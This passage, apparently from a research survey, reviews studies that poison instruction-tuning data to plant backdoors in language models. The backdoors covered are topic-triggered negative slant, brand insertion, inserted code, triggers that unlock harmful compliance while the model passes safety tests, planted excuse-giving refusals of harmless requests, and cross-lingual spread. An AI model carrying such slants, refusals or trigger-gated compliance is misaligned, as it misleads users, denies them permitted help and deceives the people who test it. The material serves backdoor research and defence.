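The main experiments used Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on 52,000 instruction–response pairs. Yan and colleagues repeated that fine-tuning but replaced 520 of the clean pairs (1%) with poisoned ones. In three attacks, the virtual prompt was an instruction to take a subtly more negative tone towards the politician, OpenAI or abortion. In the fourth, it was an instruction to insert a fixed line into any Python program.

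They tested each topic with 200 new questions and used ChatGPT to judge whether the answers were negative towards the topic. For the code, they checked whether the model's solutions to 164 standard programming problems contained the line. The table gives the percentage of answers with the planted behaviour.

| Model | Politician | OpenAI | Abortion | Line in Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned Alpaca | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
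| Unpoisoned Alpaca, instruction typed openly | 11.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Poisoned Alpaca, nothing typed | 44.5 | 72.0 | 32.0 | 39.6 |
| Teacher, instruction typed openly | 44.0 | 76.5 | 34.0 | 95.7 |

In all four attacks, poisoning Alpaca worked better than typing the same instruction into an unpoisoned copy. Alpaca follows instructions less reliably than its teacher, so the unpoisoned copy often ignored the typed request, but poisoning trained the model on examples of compliant answers. On the three topics, the poisoned model came within five points of the teacher. The questions alone did not have this effect, since at most 8.5% of Alpaca's answers on any topic were negative when Yan and colleagues trained it on the same questions with ordinary answers.

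Abortion was the hardest topic to slant negatively, apparently because the teacher was least often negative about it. The teacher was most often negative about OpenAI, and Alpaca reproduced those proportions. This seems a more direct explanation than the one Yan and colleagues suggest, which is that the pretraining text contains so much discussion of abortion, while OpenAI was a fairly new subject. Pretraining may have shaped the teacher's answers too. Abortion wasn't hard to slant positively. With a virtual prompt that asked for a positive tone, positive answers about it rose from 35.5% to 73.0%. They rose from 82.5% to 93.0% for the politician and from 82.0% to 97.0% for OpenAI, both of which had much less room to rise.

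The slant spread only slightly to related subjects. Yan and colleagues checked nine related subjects for each attack. The largest increase in negative answers was 5.3 points, for Google's AI laboratory DeepMind after the attack on OpenAI. For the politician's vice-president, the rate rose from 0% to 1.5%. The inserted line of Python appeared in 3.0% of answers to Java questions.

After the attack on the politician, GPT-4's ratings of Alpaca's answers to general requests barely changed, from 5.1 to 5.0 out of 10, but its ratings of answers about the politician fell from 7.3 to 5.3. The teacher's rating fell by about as much when it followed the instruction openly, so the slant itself probably caused the drop. Yan and colleagues read some of the answers and found the bias hard to spot without consulting other sources, but they didn't test this with other readers.

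The attack also worked on a stronger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. After Yan and colleagues poisoned it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 29% of its answers about the politician were negative, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

A virtual prompt can also be helpful. Yan and colleagues planted an instruction to reason step by step, triggered by school mathematics problems. Alpaca's accuracy on new problems rose from 5.5% to 15.5%, compared with 8.6% when they typed the instruction into the unpoisoned model.

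### Why more poison stopped helping

The rate of negative answers about the politician rose from 26% with 26 poisoned pairs to 40% with 52 and 44.5% with 260, but it was no higher with 520. Yan and colleagues attribute this saturation to the test questions, some of which ask for plain facts or the politician's achievements and so leave little room for a negative answer.

The teacher's 44.0% supports this, because even with the instruction in its prompt, the teacher answered negatively less than half the time. It also wrote the poisoned answers, so many of those were presumably not negative either. Alpaca had apparently learned nearly all it could from these examples, and more of them couldn't make it answer negatively more often. A blunter virtual prompt might have raised that limit, but it would also have made the poisoned answers easier to notice.

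The inserted code first appeared at about 260 poisoned pairs, and its rate levelled off only at 1,040. At 520 pairs, the rate was still far below the teacher's 95.7%. To explain this, Yan and colleagues point to the line's variable position, its irrelevance to the request, and a mismatch between training and testing. In the poisoned pairs, the model had to write programs from a description, while in the test problems it had to complete programs that someone had begun.

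Clean examples on the trigger topic weaken a backdoor, and the training data also contained more of them for the code attack. Alpaca's original training set had 131 requests for Python programs but only seven instructions that mentioned the politician. With 260 poisoned pairs, those Python examples alone lowered the success rate from 29.3% to 17.1%.

### AutoPoison: a hidden instruction without a topic

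At about the same time, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, developed a similar method called AutoPoison. The attacker takes ordinary instructions from an existing dataset, adds a hidden request to each, has GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them, and then deletes the request. The instructions are chosen at random and cover many subjects, so there is no trigger scenario. The trained model is meant to follow the hidden request wherever it can.

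"On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning" describes two behaviours planted through poisoned examples. In content injection, the model's answers mention a brand, such as McDonald's. In over-refusal, the model declines harmless requests and gives a plausible reason. The researchers fine-tuned three of Meta's OPT models, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters, on 52,000 examples, of which 1% to 10% were poisoned. The test questions came from a separate collection written by people.

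The share of answers that mentioned the brand rose with the poisoning rate, and larger OPT models were more susceptible. When asked for dinner-party ideas, a poisoned model proposed a party themed on the brand. For comparison, Shu and colleagues inserted a short phrase containing the brand's name at a random place in existing answers. This affected the model less than AutoPoison did and produced less natural training data, with a perplexity of 7.38 against 4.86 for AutoPoison and 3.90 for the unaltered answers. An invented brand affected the model more than McDonald's did. A poisoned model could also reproduce a web link exactly. Llama 2 was more resistant than the first Llama or OPT at a similar size, at least when no more than 5% of the data was poisoned.

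To measure over-refusal, Shu and colleagues counted only refusals that gave a reason. When they trained on one stock refusal, these became rarer as the poisoning rate rose, because the stock message gave no specific reason. AutoPoison's refusals varied with the question, and the model trained on them produced new excuses for questions it hadn't seen. Users are more likely to believe such an excuse than a fixed message. However, GPT-4 rated the refusals in the poisoned data at an average of 4.36 out of 10, compared with 8.07 for clean answers and 7.95 for answers with the brand inserted.

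Shu and colleagues report that the attack did no significant damage to general ability. Part of the evidence is weak. The 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model scored 25.4% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, both before and after poisoning. Guessing would score 25%, so the test could hardly have shown a loss of ability.

Yan and colleagues compared the two methods by giving AutoPoison the same virtual prompts and the same 1% poisoning rate. With AutoPoison, the share of negative answers was 10.5% for the politician, 34.5% for OpenAI and 22.0% for abortion, and the line of Python never appeared. All four results are well below those in the table above. Most randomly chosen instructions have nothing to do with the politician or with programming, so few of the teacher's answers could demonstrate the behaviour. The comparison shows how much it matters to poison questions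 on the chosen topic, but it isn't a fair measure of AutoPoison at its own task of changing the model's answers on every subject.

### Agents that write the poisoned data

Both methods need someone to choose the topic and write the hidden instruction. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives more of the work to a language-model agent, a program that completes a task in several steps, using the result of each step in the next. The agent proposes a phrase that suits a given topic, writes poisoned pairs around it, revises unnatural pairs up to three times and then starts the fine-tuning. With 100 poisoned pairs and an 8-billion-parameter model, the process took about 21 minutes and cost roughly 30 cents in computing time, plus two cents for the agent's queries.

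The training sets combined 1,000 clean pairs from Alpaca's data with 10 to 200 poisoned ones. The reported poisoning rate for 200 pairs is 20%, but they make up 16.7% of the combined set. One backdoor made the model recommend McDonald's, and the other made it state that McDonald's is a famous AI company. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Planted behaviour | Model | 10 pairs | 50 pairs | 100 pairs | 200 pairs |
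|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending the brand | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60.7 | 66.1 | 89.0 | 96.3 |
| Recommending the brand | Mistral, 7 billion | 46.3 | 74.1 | 92.8 | 94.2 |
| Recommending the brand | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 30.8 | 62.8 | 82.5 | 94.7 |
| Making the false claim | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25.5 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 98.3 |
| Making the false claim | Mistral, 7 billion | 60.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
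| Making the false claim | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 13.1 | 23.3 | 43.7 | 63.1 |

The study's headline figure of more than 90% success with 200 pairs doesn't hold for the false claim on Qwen. The results table also has no unpoisoned model as a baseline for the recommendations. The trigger phrase names the kind of food McDonald's sells, and an unpoisoned model would often mention the best-known chain in reply, so some of the success with ten pairs could have occurred without the poisoning. The missing baseline matters less for the false claim, which no unpoisoned model would make.

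The agent's triggers were no more effective than handmade ones. With 100 pairs of the false claim on Qwen, AutoBackdoor reached 43.7% and two handmade designs reached 46.9% and 48.7%, although Li, Li and colleagues write that AutoBackdoor beat both. The agent's advantage was that its poisoned examples looked more natural. GPT-4 scored them 5.00 in every setting, on a scale where higher means less suspicious, against about 2.00 for an inserted rare token. Automation also makes the attack easy to repeat on new subjects. With 200 pairs each, Li, Li and colleagues planted medical misinformation, financial fraud and political bias, with ASRs of about 98%. On GPT-4o mini, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the recommendation backdoor reached 47.1% with ten pairs and 98.0% with 100.

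The attack was much less effective on a harder task. Li, Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write peer reviews, using 2,247 papers and reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and tried to make it recommend acceptance whenever a paper contained the trigger. Training on clean and poisoned reviews together hardly planted the backdoor. When they trained on clean reviews first and added the poison afterwards, the attack success rate was 8% with a tenth of the second-stage data poisoned and 56% with half of it poisoned. They suspect that the length of a paper dilutes a short trigger.

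AutoBackdoor's triggers are fixed phrases that fit a topic, and its test prompts contained the same phrases. The triggers look natural, but the experiments don't show that the model would respond to the same topic in other words. Yan and colleagues' test is stronger on this point because they required the test questions to be worded differently from the training questions.

### Bias tied to one task

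*PoisonForge* (Sun and colleagues) attached the planted behaviour to a kind of task instead of a subject. Ten poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones made models insert a chosen detail into poems, with an average attack success rate of 38.8%. Variations on this experiment help show what a model learns from so few examples.

In one version, the detail could be any year from a list of 56. The ten poisoned poems contained seven of these years, but the trained models used an average of 39, and 82% of the years in their output had not appeared in those poems. The models had learned a general rule to mention a year of this kind. When the detail was a person's name, they mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen. A model therefore seems able to infer a hidden instruction from ten examples when the instruction describes a narrow category, but not when the category is as varied as personal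 names.

The baseline is again uncertain. Sun and colleagues checked that the models never mentioned the chosen details in other tasks before fine-tuning. But one of the fixed details in poems was the word "birds", which an unpoisoned model might well use anyway. This could also affect their finding that words more common in pretraining text were easier to plant. Shu and colleagues found the reverse with their invented brand, and Sun and colleagues compared only four fixed details, so how familiarity affects the attack remains unclear.

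The training method had a much larger effect. The average ASR was 43.1% when Sun and colleagues trained adapters and 4.7% when they trained all the weights. They suggest that adapters concentrate the poison's influence in a small set of weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for the adapters, which could explain much of the gap, since the learning rate strongly affected other backdoors. Computing the loss on the instruction as well as the response cut the ASR from 38.6% to 17.7%.

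The attack was also weaker on other tasks, with an average ASR of 22.0% when the model had to expand a summary into a story and 12.3% when it had to write a story from a list of facts. These tasks supply more of the content in advance, which leaves less room for an inserted detail. Long texts were harder to poison, but placing the chosen year in the first fifth of each poisoned response raised the ASR for 1,000-word texts from 13.2% to 45.6%.

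### Whether a topic is a trigger

A topic is a trigger by the definition given at the start. Yan and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, theirs is a targeted poisoning attack and that they use the word "backdoor" loosely, because the topic is the core of the user's request, whereas a conventional trigger is added to it. Sun and colleagues and *Localize-and-Detect* likewise describe poisoning a task as an attack without an explicit trigger.

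An attacker who uses a rare phrase as a trigger has to get it into a prompt, but when the trigger is a topic, every user who asks about it activates the slant without knowing, and the attacker never needs access to the finished system. This suits propaganda and advertising, where the attacker wants to reach as many people as possible.

A trigger can also be a detail that normally appears in the input, such as the user's identity in a security alert. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to review security alerts and dismiss genuine ones that came from a particular user. An intruder who controlled that user's account would benefit from the backdoor simply by using the account, and analysts who rely on the model would see an ordinary alert that it had dismissed.

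Filters that delete odd words don't help against a topic trigger, because removing the topic would change the question. Topic triggers are easier to test for in one respect, because a developer doesn't need to guess a secret phrase, but the developer still has to think of the right topic and have an unpoisoned model for comparison. Asking the poisoned and unpoisoned models the same 200 questions about the politician would reveal the negative slant. Without the unpoisoned model, a developer could mistake a positive slant for the ordinary leaning of the training data, since even the unpoisoned Alpaca answered positively about the politician 82.5% of the time.

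## Triggers that unlock harmful compliance

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with crimes, threats or fraud. A backdoor can make a model comply with these requests when they contain the trigger, while still refusing them otherwise. Researchers often call this a jailbreak backdoor, after jailbreaking, the practice of getting a model past its safety training. This kind of backdoor serves someone who knows the trigger and wants the harmful answer, unlike one that slants answers, which misleads the person asking.

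### Why safety tests miss it

A typical safety test gives a model a fixed list of harmful requests and counts the refusals. A backdoored model refuses these requests and passes unless one of the requests contains the trigger. Testers can't find the trigger by trying every possible phrase, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 125 trillion three-word phrases.

A model that refuses harmful requests without the trigger may still comply when the trigger is present, and a high attack success rate (ASR) alone may only mean that the model complies with everything. Researchers therefore need to measure compliance both with and without the trigger. According to *ELBA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on language models, most earlier benchmarks focused on ASR and neglected stealth and performance on clean inputs.

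Studies also differ in what they count as compliance. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts any response that isn't a refusal, which would include evasive or useless answers. Other researchers ask a second model to judge whether the response is harmful. This difference may explain why two groups got different results when they tested the unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on requests from AdvBench, a public collection of 500 harmful requests. One group found that the model refused all of them, and the other found that it complied with 21%. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

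### A backdoor planted through a fine-tuning service

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In half of their 200 training examples, a harmful request ended in a trigger of three arbitrary words and the response complied. In the other half, the harmful request had no trigger and the response refused.

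They tested the model on 330 new requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of responses with the maximum score.

| Model | Trigger in the request | Most harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | No | 1.8 |
| Fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, with no trigger and no refusals | No | 91.8 |
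| Backdoored | No | 4.2 |
| Backdoored | Yes | 63.3 |

Without the trigger, the backdoored model gave about 14 of the most harmful responses, compared with about 6 before fine-tuning. A tester who noticed the increase could easily attribute it to fine-tuning rather than a backdoor, because Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that training on harmless data also weakens refusals. They don't report how the original model responds when the trigger is added to requests, but three arbitrary words are unlikely to cause a rise to 63.3% on their own.

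The backdoored model was less compliant than the model that had simply lost its refusals. The maximum-score measure somewhat exaggerates the difference, since the average harmfulness score was 3.84 for the backdoored model with the trigger and 4.82 for the other model.

### Keeping the refusals

When harmful examples contain no trigger and no refusals accompany them, the model stops refusing almost everything, as the second row of the table shows. Any safety test would reveal this. Li, Liu and colleagues call this kind of general loss "safety alignment drift" and distinguish it from a triggered backdoor, though they note that one attack can cause both.

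Adding a trigger to the harmful examples would probably not be enough to keep a model from complying with harmful requests that lack the trigger. If every harmful request in the training set has the trigger and a compliant answer, training never penalises the model for complying with all harmful requests. Refusals of requests without the trigger supply that penalty, much as Huang and colleagues' negative examples taught a model to respond only when both parts of a composite trigger were present. Qi, Zeng and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the refusals, because their backdoored model was trained with both a trigger and refusals, and the other model with neither.

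An attacker who fine-tunes a model alone has to include refusals in the training data, but an outside contributor might not have to, since the developer's own safety data would normally contain many.

Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, used only 20 harmful requests, taken from AdvBench. Each request appeared twice in the training data, once with the trigger and a compliant response and once without the trigger and with a refusal. They mixed these examples with 400 to 1,000 harmless conversations and fine-tuned two Llama 2 chat models and GPT-3.5 Turbo. One trigger was a few unrelated words at the end of the request. Another was a literary passage, longer than the request, split between its beginning and end.

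The table shows results for 300 other AdvBench requests and for TDC 2023, a separate set of 50. GPT-4 judged the responses. In the last two columns, the first figure is the percentage of requests the model complied with when the trigger was present, and the second is the percentage it refused when the trigger was absent.

| Model | Test requests | Refusals before poisoning | Short trigger | Long trigger |
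|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | AdvBench | 100 | 94.7 / 96.7 | 96.3 / 100 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | AdvBench | 99.7 | 97.3 / 97.0 | 99.0 / 99.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AdvBench | 85.3 | 95.0 / 100 | 96.0 / 100 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | TDC | 98 | 84 / 86 | 88 / 82 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | TDC | 98 | 90 / 84 | 92 / 92 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | TDC | 84 | 72 / 100 | 88 / 100 |

On AdvBench, the Llama 2 models refused almost as often as before, but the refusals in their training data also came from AdvBench. On TDC, their refusal rates fell by 6 to 16 points, and when the trigger was a short everyday phrase, the larger model's rate fell by 30 points, to 68%. A safety test is therefore more likely to reveal the drop in refusals if its requests differ from those the attacker used. However, TDC has only fifty requests, and some of the drop may come from the harmless conversations in the training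 data, since Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken a model's safety.

Without the trigger, the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo refused every request on both tests, while the original model refused only about 85%. An auditor who compared these results would conclude that fine-tuning had made the model safer.

Other tests might raise suspicion. With the long trigger, the models' scores on MT-Bench, which rates general answers out of ten, fell by 0.45 to 0.6 points. Souly and colleagues closely examined a Llama 3.1 model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests and showed no harmful compliance without the trigger. But it also refused 39% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, compared with 6% for the original model. Most of that increase was due to the fine-tuning, since a model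 fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without poison refused 29%. The poisoned model also scored lower than the original on three tests of science and everyday reasoning, but higher than the model fine-tuned without poison. A developer who compared it only with the original could see that something had changed, but not that the cause was a backdoor.

The models usually needed something close to the whole trigger. When Souly and colleagues used a similar-looking phrase instead, the same model behaved normally 93% of the time. When Cao and colleagues removed random words from their long trigger, the smaller Llama 2's compliance fell from 96.3% to 86.7% with a quarter of the words missing, 63.3% with half missing and 8.3% with three quarters missing. None of the trigger's six phrases worked on more than 6.7% of requests by itself, so a tester who happened to use one of them would probably not notice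 the backdoor.

### Jailbreak results in BackdoorLLM

Li, Huang and colleagues ran the jailbreak test with the same five triggers and four chat models as their refusal test. They trained the smaller Llama 2 on 400 harmful AdvBench requests that contained the trigger, paired with harmful responses, and 400 without the trigger, paired with the model's original refusals. Each table cell gives the compliance rate without the trigger, then with it, in per cent.

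| Trigger | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned model | 21 / 26 | 11 / 16 | 34 / 32 | 84 / 83 |
| Made-up word at a random place | 35 / 88 | 9 / 91 | 37 / 87 | 58 / 90 |
| Phrase naming a topic, at the start | 38 / 82 | 12 / 96 | 38 / 82 | 62 / 88 |
| Phrase giving the year, at the start | 32 / 83 | 10 / 93 | 38 / 79 | 56 / 88 |
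| One of the three, chosen at random | 36 / 84 | 11 / 84 | 36 / 86 | 61 / 86 |
| All three together | 27 / 85 | 9 / 86 | 32 / 88 | 51 / 94 |

The larger Llama 2 model showed the clearest backdoor. It complied with 84% to 96% of requests containing the trigger, but without the trigger it was no more compliant than the unpoisoned model.

Attack success rates on Mistral are just as high, but the backdoor added at most 11 percentage points, because the unpoisoned model already complied with 83% of triggered requests. The training mainly taught Mistral to refuse more often when the trigger was absent, and it still complied with more than half of those requests. Li, Huang and colleagues cite rates of about 61% without the trigger as a sign of Mistral's inherent weakness, but those rates come from poisoned models, and the original model was even more vulnerable.

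The backdoor in the smaller Llama 2 seems to leak, with compliance without the trigger rising from 21% to between 27% and 38%. The 21% baseline may be unreliable, though. Li, Huang and colleagues describe a test set of 120 requests, but before rounding, the four unpoisoned rates for the Llama 2 models exactly match 2, 3, 4 and 5 successes out of 19. If they used only 19 requests for this baseline, a single response would change it by about five points, and the leak could be much smaller or larger.

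Small differences between triggers also mean little, since the phrase giving the year reached 95% instead of 83% with the same number of poisoned examples in another series of runs, apparently on the smaller Llama 2. A quarter as many poisoned examples still gave an attack success rate above 80% for each of three triggers in that series. Li, Huang and colleagues also report rates of 84% to 100% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 81% to 86% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They don't report rates without the trigger for these two models, so the results don't show whether the backdoors were hidden.

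### Is the ability already there?

A jailbreak backdoor may be easier to plant than one that flips the verdict on a review, which has to override the evidence in the text. If the model learned how to answer harmful requests from its pretraining text, and safety training only taught it not to, the poisoned examples only have to make the refusal depend on the trigger, not teach the answers. The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed.

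The best evidence that triggers unlock harmful content a model can already write comes from Cao and colleagues' work on the Llama 2 models. Their twenty poisoned responses only began to agree to the request and contained none of the harmful content, so they can't have taught the models what to write. After training, the models still wrote full harmful answers when the trigger appeared. The same reasoning applies when about a hundred harmful examples make a model comply with hundreds of requests it never saw in training.

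GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, learned to produce only the agreeable opening when Cao and colleagues trained it on the incomplete responses, so they had to give it complete answers. They attribute this to its strong ability to follow instructions. The model already had the knowledge, since it answered every AdvBench request after they had trained away its refusals, but it had learned to imitate the poisoned response rather than to stop refusing. Whether a trigger releases an existing ability therefore depends on the model as well as on the ability.

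The phrase giving the year provides weaker evidence that harmful compliance needs less of a signal than refusal. In *BackdoorLLM*, it was a poor trigger for refusals on three of the four models but worked about as well as the other triggers for harmful compliance. The two tests used different training data, which could also explain the difference.

A behaviour can be hard to plant even when the model is already capable of it. Chat models can already refuse requests, yet Muhamed and colleagues' randomly chosen examples planted refusals far less often than harmful compliance. The difficulty probably also depends on what the model has to unlearn. Refusing an ordinary request goes against nearly all of its instruction tuning, while answering a harmful one goes against only its safety training and fits its general tendency to be helpful.

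Success rates don't settle whether harmful compliance takes more poisoned examples to plant than misclassification. Li, Huang and colleagues tested sentiment and jailbreak backdoors on the same four models with the same triggers. The sentiment backdoors succeeded 96% to 99% of the time on average, and the jailbreak backdoors 84% to 90%. But the unpoisoned models already gave the attacker's sentiment label about half the time, and it is hard to tell from a rate close to 100% how many examples a behaviour needs. A fair comparison would plant both behaviours in one model with the same training settings and find the smallest number of poisoned examples that works for each.

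Souly and colleagues point out that before safety training, a model normally continues a harmful text with more harmful text. If jailbreak triggers work by switching off refusals, one planted during pretraining should teach the model very little, because there are no refusals to switch off yet. That would help explain why Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak backdoor, unlike their gibberish one, did not persist through the later training.

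A more direct test would train two models on the same poisoned examples, where only one model had seen a certain kind of dangerous information in pretraining and the examples covered other subjects. If the hypothesis is right, the trigger should make both models agree to requests for that information, but only the model that had seen it should give a useful answer. The harm a jailbreak backdoor can do would then depend mainly on what the model knows, so the same few dozen examples would enable more harm in a more capable model.

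## Transfer across languages and prompt formats

For most of the backdoors described so far, researchers did the poisoning and testing in English, with test prompts laid out like the training examples. Chatbot users write in many languages, ask follow-up questions and sometimes want an answer in a different language from the question. A trigger that still works in these situations does more damage for the same amount of poisoned data. In *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that training-data filters mostly target widely used languages. An attacker could therefore poison data in a language that developers check less carefully and still affect people who use other languages.

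### Poisoning one or two of twelve languages

He et al. fine-tuned BLOOM, an openly available multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, on 5,000 instruction–response pairs in each of twelve languages. They poisoned 20% of the pairs in one language, or 1.7% of the training data. The trigger was a short sentence at the end of the instruction saying that the user likes the topic. For testing, they translated this sentence into the language of each prompt, so the triggers in unpoisoned languages had not appeared in training.

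The simplest planted behaviour was a fixed hostile sentence in English. The attack success rate (ASR) was above 99% in the poisoned language, but the backdoor spread unevenly to other languages, mainly when the poison was in Russian, Japanese, Vietnamese or Chinese. Poisoning Chinese, for example, gave an ASR above 50% in English and Vietnamese. When He and colleagues poisoned 20% of the data in both Portuguese and Vietnamese, the ASR averaged 71.3% over the twelve languages and was above 98% in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese.

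They also planted refusals and a brand name. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote refusals with a plausible excuse, in English or in the language of the question. In the brand-name attack, the answers began with the name of a defunct airline. The table shows the ASR in per cent when they poisoned the Spanish and Indonesian training examples. The averages for each language group come from their figures for individual languages.

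| Planted behaviour | Spanish, Indonesian (poisoned) | English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese, Chinese | German, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Thai | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile sentence in English | 100 | 96.4 | 11.5 | 61.6 |
| Refusal in English | 99.9 | 99.6 | 39.8 | 74.7 |
| Refusal in the language of the question | 99.6 | 85.3 | 12.7 | 57.4 |
| Brand name | 100 | 99.1 | 1.2 | 58.5 |

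The average over all twelve languages includes the two poisoned ones and does not show the sharp split among the other ten. He and colleagues attribute this split to BLOOM's pretraining text, which did not include German, Russian, Japanese, Korean or Thai. Their explanation fits most of the figures but not those for Russian. The hostile sentence appeared on 46.8% of triggered Russian prompts when Spanish and Indonesian were poisoned, and on more than 98% when Portuguese and Vietnamese were. Russian and Japanese were also among the languages from which the backdoor spread best, although BLOOM was not pretrained on either.

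BLOOM's general ability in a language is also a poor predictor of whether the backdoor works in it. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score about 33%, the unpoisoned model scored 39.0% in Chinese and 38.5% in Thai. But for each of the four behaviours, the backdoor worked on at least 92% of Chinese prompts and at most 14.2% of Thai prompts.

Transfer increased with the poisoning rate up to 20% of the examples in each poisoned language and then levelled off. At 5%, or 500 poisoned examples in total, the attack success rate still averaged more than 65% for refusals in English, and more than 40% for the hostile sentence and for refusals in the language of the question. These averages include the two poisoned languages, which can contribute up to 17 points.

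### GPT-4o after training on one language

He and colleagues changed the design for OpenAI's models, which were already instruction-tuned. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples in a single language, 20% of them poisoned with refusals in the language of the question. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, poisoned French data gave an attack success rate above 95% in European languages and above 80% in Asian languages except Thai. Poisoned Chinese data averaged 88.7% over the twelve languages. In GPT-4o, the averages were 99.5% for French and 99.7% for Chinese.

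The choice of source language also mattered much less for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When He and colleagues poisoned the Thai data, the average ASR in the other languages was 3.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 95.0% for GPT-4o. When they poisoned the English data, it was 70.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 97.0% for GPT-4o. The brand name was harder to spread, but with poisoned French data, the ASR in Asian languages rose from 71.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 94.8% for GPT-4o.

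These rates depend on an unusual training set. Poisoned examples made up a fifth of the fine-tuning data, and the set contained no clean examples in other languages. By comparison, 1.7% of the data was poisoned when He and colleagues targeted one of BLOOM's twelve languages. The GPT-4o experiments therefore don't show how far the backdoor would spread if a developer combined a contaminated French dataset with clean data in eleven other languages. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that clean data without the trigger would not weaken the backdoor much in French, but they provide little evidence about the other languages.

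The effect on ordinary prompts is also less clear for GPT-4o than for BLOOM. He and colleagues' tests of normal performance include a model trained on the hostile sentence, which they did not plant in OpenAI's models, so they evidently ran these tests on BLOOM. The tests don't show how often the poisoned GPT-4o refuses Thai or Korean prompts that lack the trigger. The trigger is easy to set off by accident. GPT-4o refused more than 95% of requests that ended in any of four reworded versions of the trigger sentence, so a user who mentions being fascinated by a subject might get a refusal.

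### A replication with no transfer

Li and colleagues tried to reproduce the attack for their 2026 survey and found no transfer between languages. They used three smaller models, the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, and trained them on 2,000 examples each in English, Chinese and French. They altered 200 responses in either English or Chinese to mention McDonald's, either by inserting the phrase at a random place or by having GPT-5.1 rewrite the response to include it naturally. They tested each model on 300 prompts in each language. The attack success rate was 0% in all 24 combinations of model, method, poisoned language and unpoisoned test language.

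They suggest that models of this size represent different languages too separately for a backdoor to cross between them. He and colleagues' results for smaller versions of BLOOM make this unlikely to be the full explanation. For refusals in the language of the question, the 7.1-billion-parameter model's average ASR was almost twice the 560-million-parameter model's, so the smaller model must have averaged about 29% or more. Even if both poisoned languages reached 100%, the other ten would have averaged at least 14%, which means the backdoor transferred to some extent in a model about half the size of the smallest Llama.

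A more basic problem is that poisoning English hardly produced a backdoor even in English. The 3-billion-parameter Llama mentioned McDonald's in only two or three of 300 English answers (0.7% or 1.0%), so there was almost no backdoor to spread to French. The tests with poisoned Chinese are more informative because the rates were higher, but they make up only half of the 24.

The backdoor may be missing because the poisoned instructions contained no trigger. Li and colleagues describe the altered responses but mention no trigger in the instructions. If there was none, a tenth of the English training answers mentioned a restaurant, and nothing in the questions indicated which ones. In another of their reruns, which deliberately used no trigger, poisoning 10% of the data made the same three models mention McDonald's in only 4.0% to 7.4% of their answers. The planted phrase also differed between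 English and Chinese, whereas He and colleagues used one brand name throughout. The replication therefore doesn't show whether He and colleagues' attack fails on small models.

### One trigger in six languages

Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, planted working backdoors, with mixed results on transfer. They trained three models to rate how toxic a sentence is in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Hindi. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Google's Gemma (7 billion) and Cohere's Aya Expanse (8 billion), which was designed for multilingual use. They poisoned one language at a time by adding a meaningless two-letter string to neutral sentences and labelling them toxic. They used 600, 800 or 1,000 poisoned examples, which they report as 2.5%, 3.3% and 4.2% of the training data. These figures imply about 4,000 training sentences per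 language, so the poisoned examples made up 15% to 25% of the data in the targeted language.

Beniwal and colleagues report average ASRs at the 3.3% rate of 71.6% for Gemma, 18.4% for Llama and 13.5% for Aya. They describe these as cross-lingual transfer, but the averages include results in the poisoned language itself. Using their figures for each pair of languages, each cell of the table gives the average ASR in the poisoned language, then in the other five, in per cent.

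| Model | 2.5% poisoned | 3.3% poisoned | 4.2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse, 8 billion | 73.4 / 2.3 | 74.8 / 1.2 | 74.6 / 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 22.8 / 4.0 | 55.6 / 10.9 | 88.0 / 8.6 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 96.0 / 57.8 | 97.5 / 66.4 | 89.2 / 13.8 |

An unpoisoned model labeled fewer than 1% of the triggered sentences toxic in any language, so Gemma's backdoor clearly spread to other languages at the two lower rates. Aya's backdoor did not spread, although it worked in the poisoned language about three quarters of the time. Llama's spread a little, mainly to German and Portuguese.

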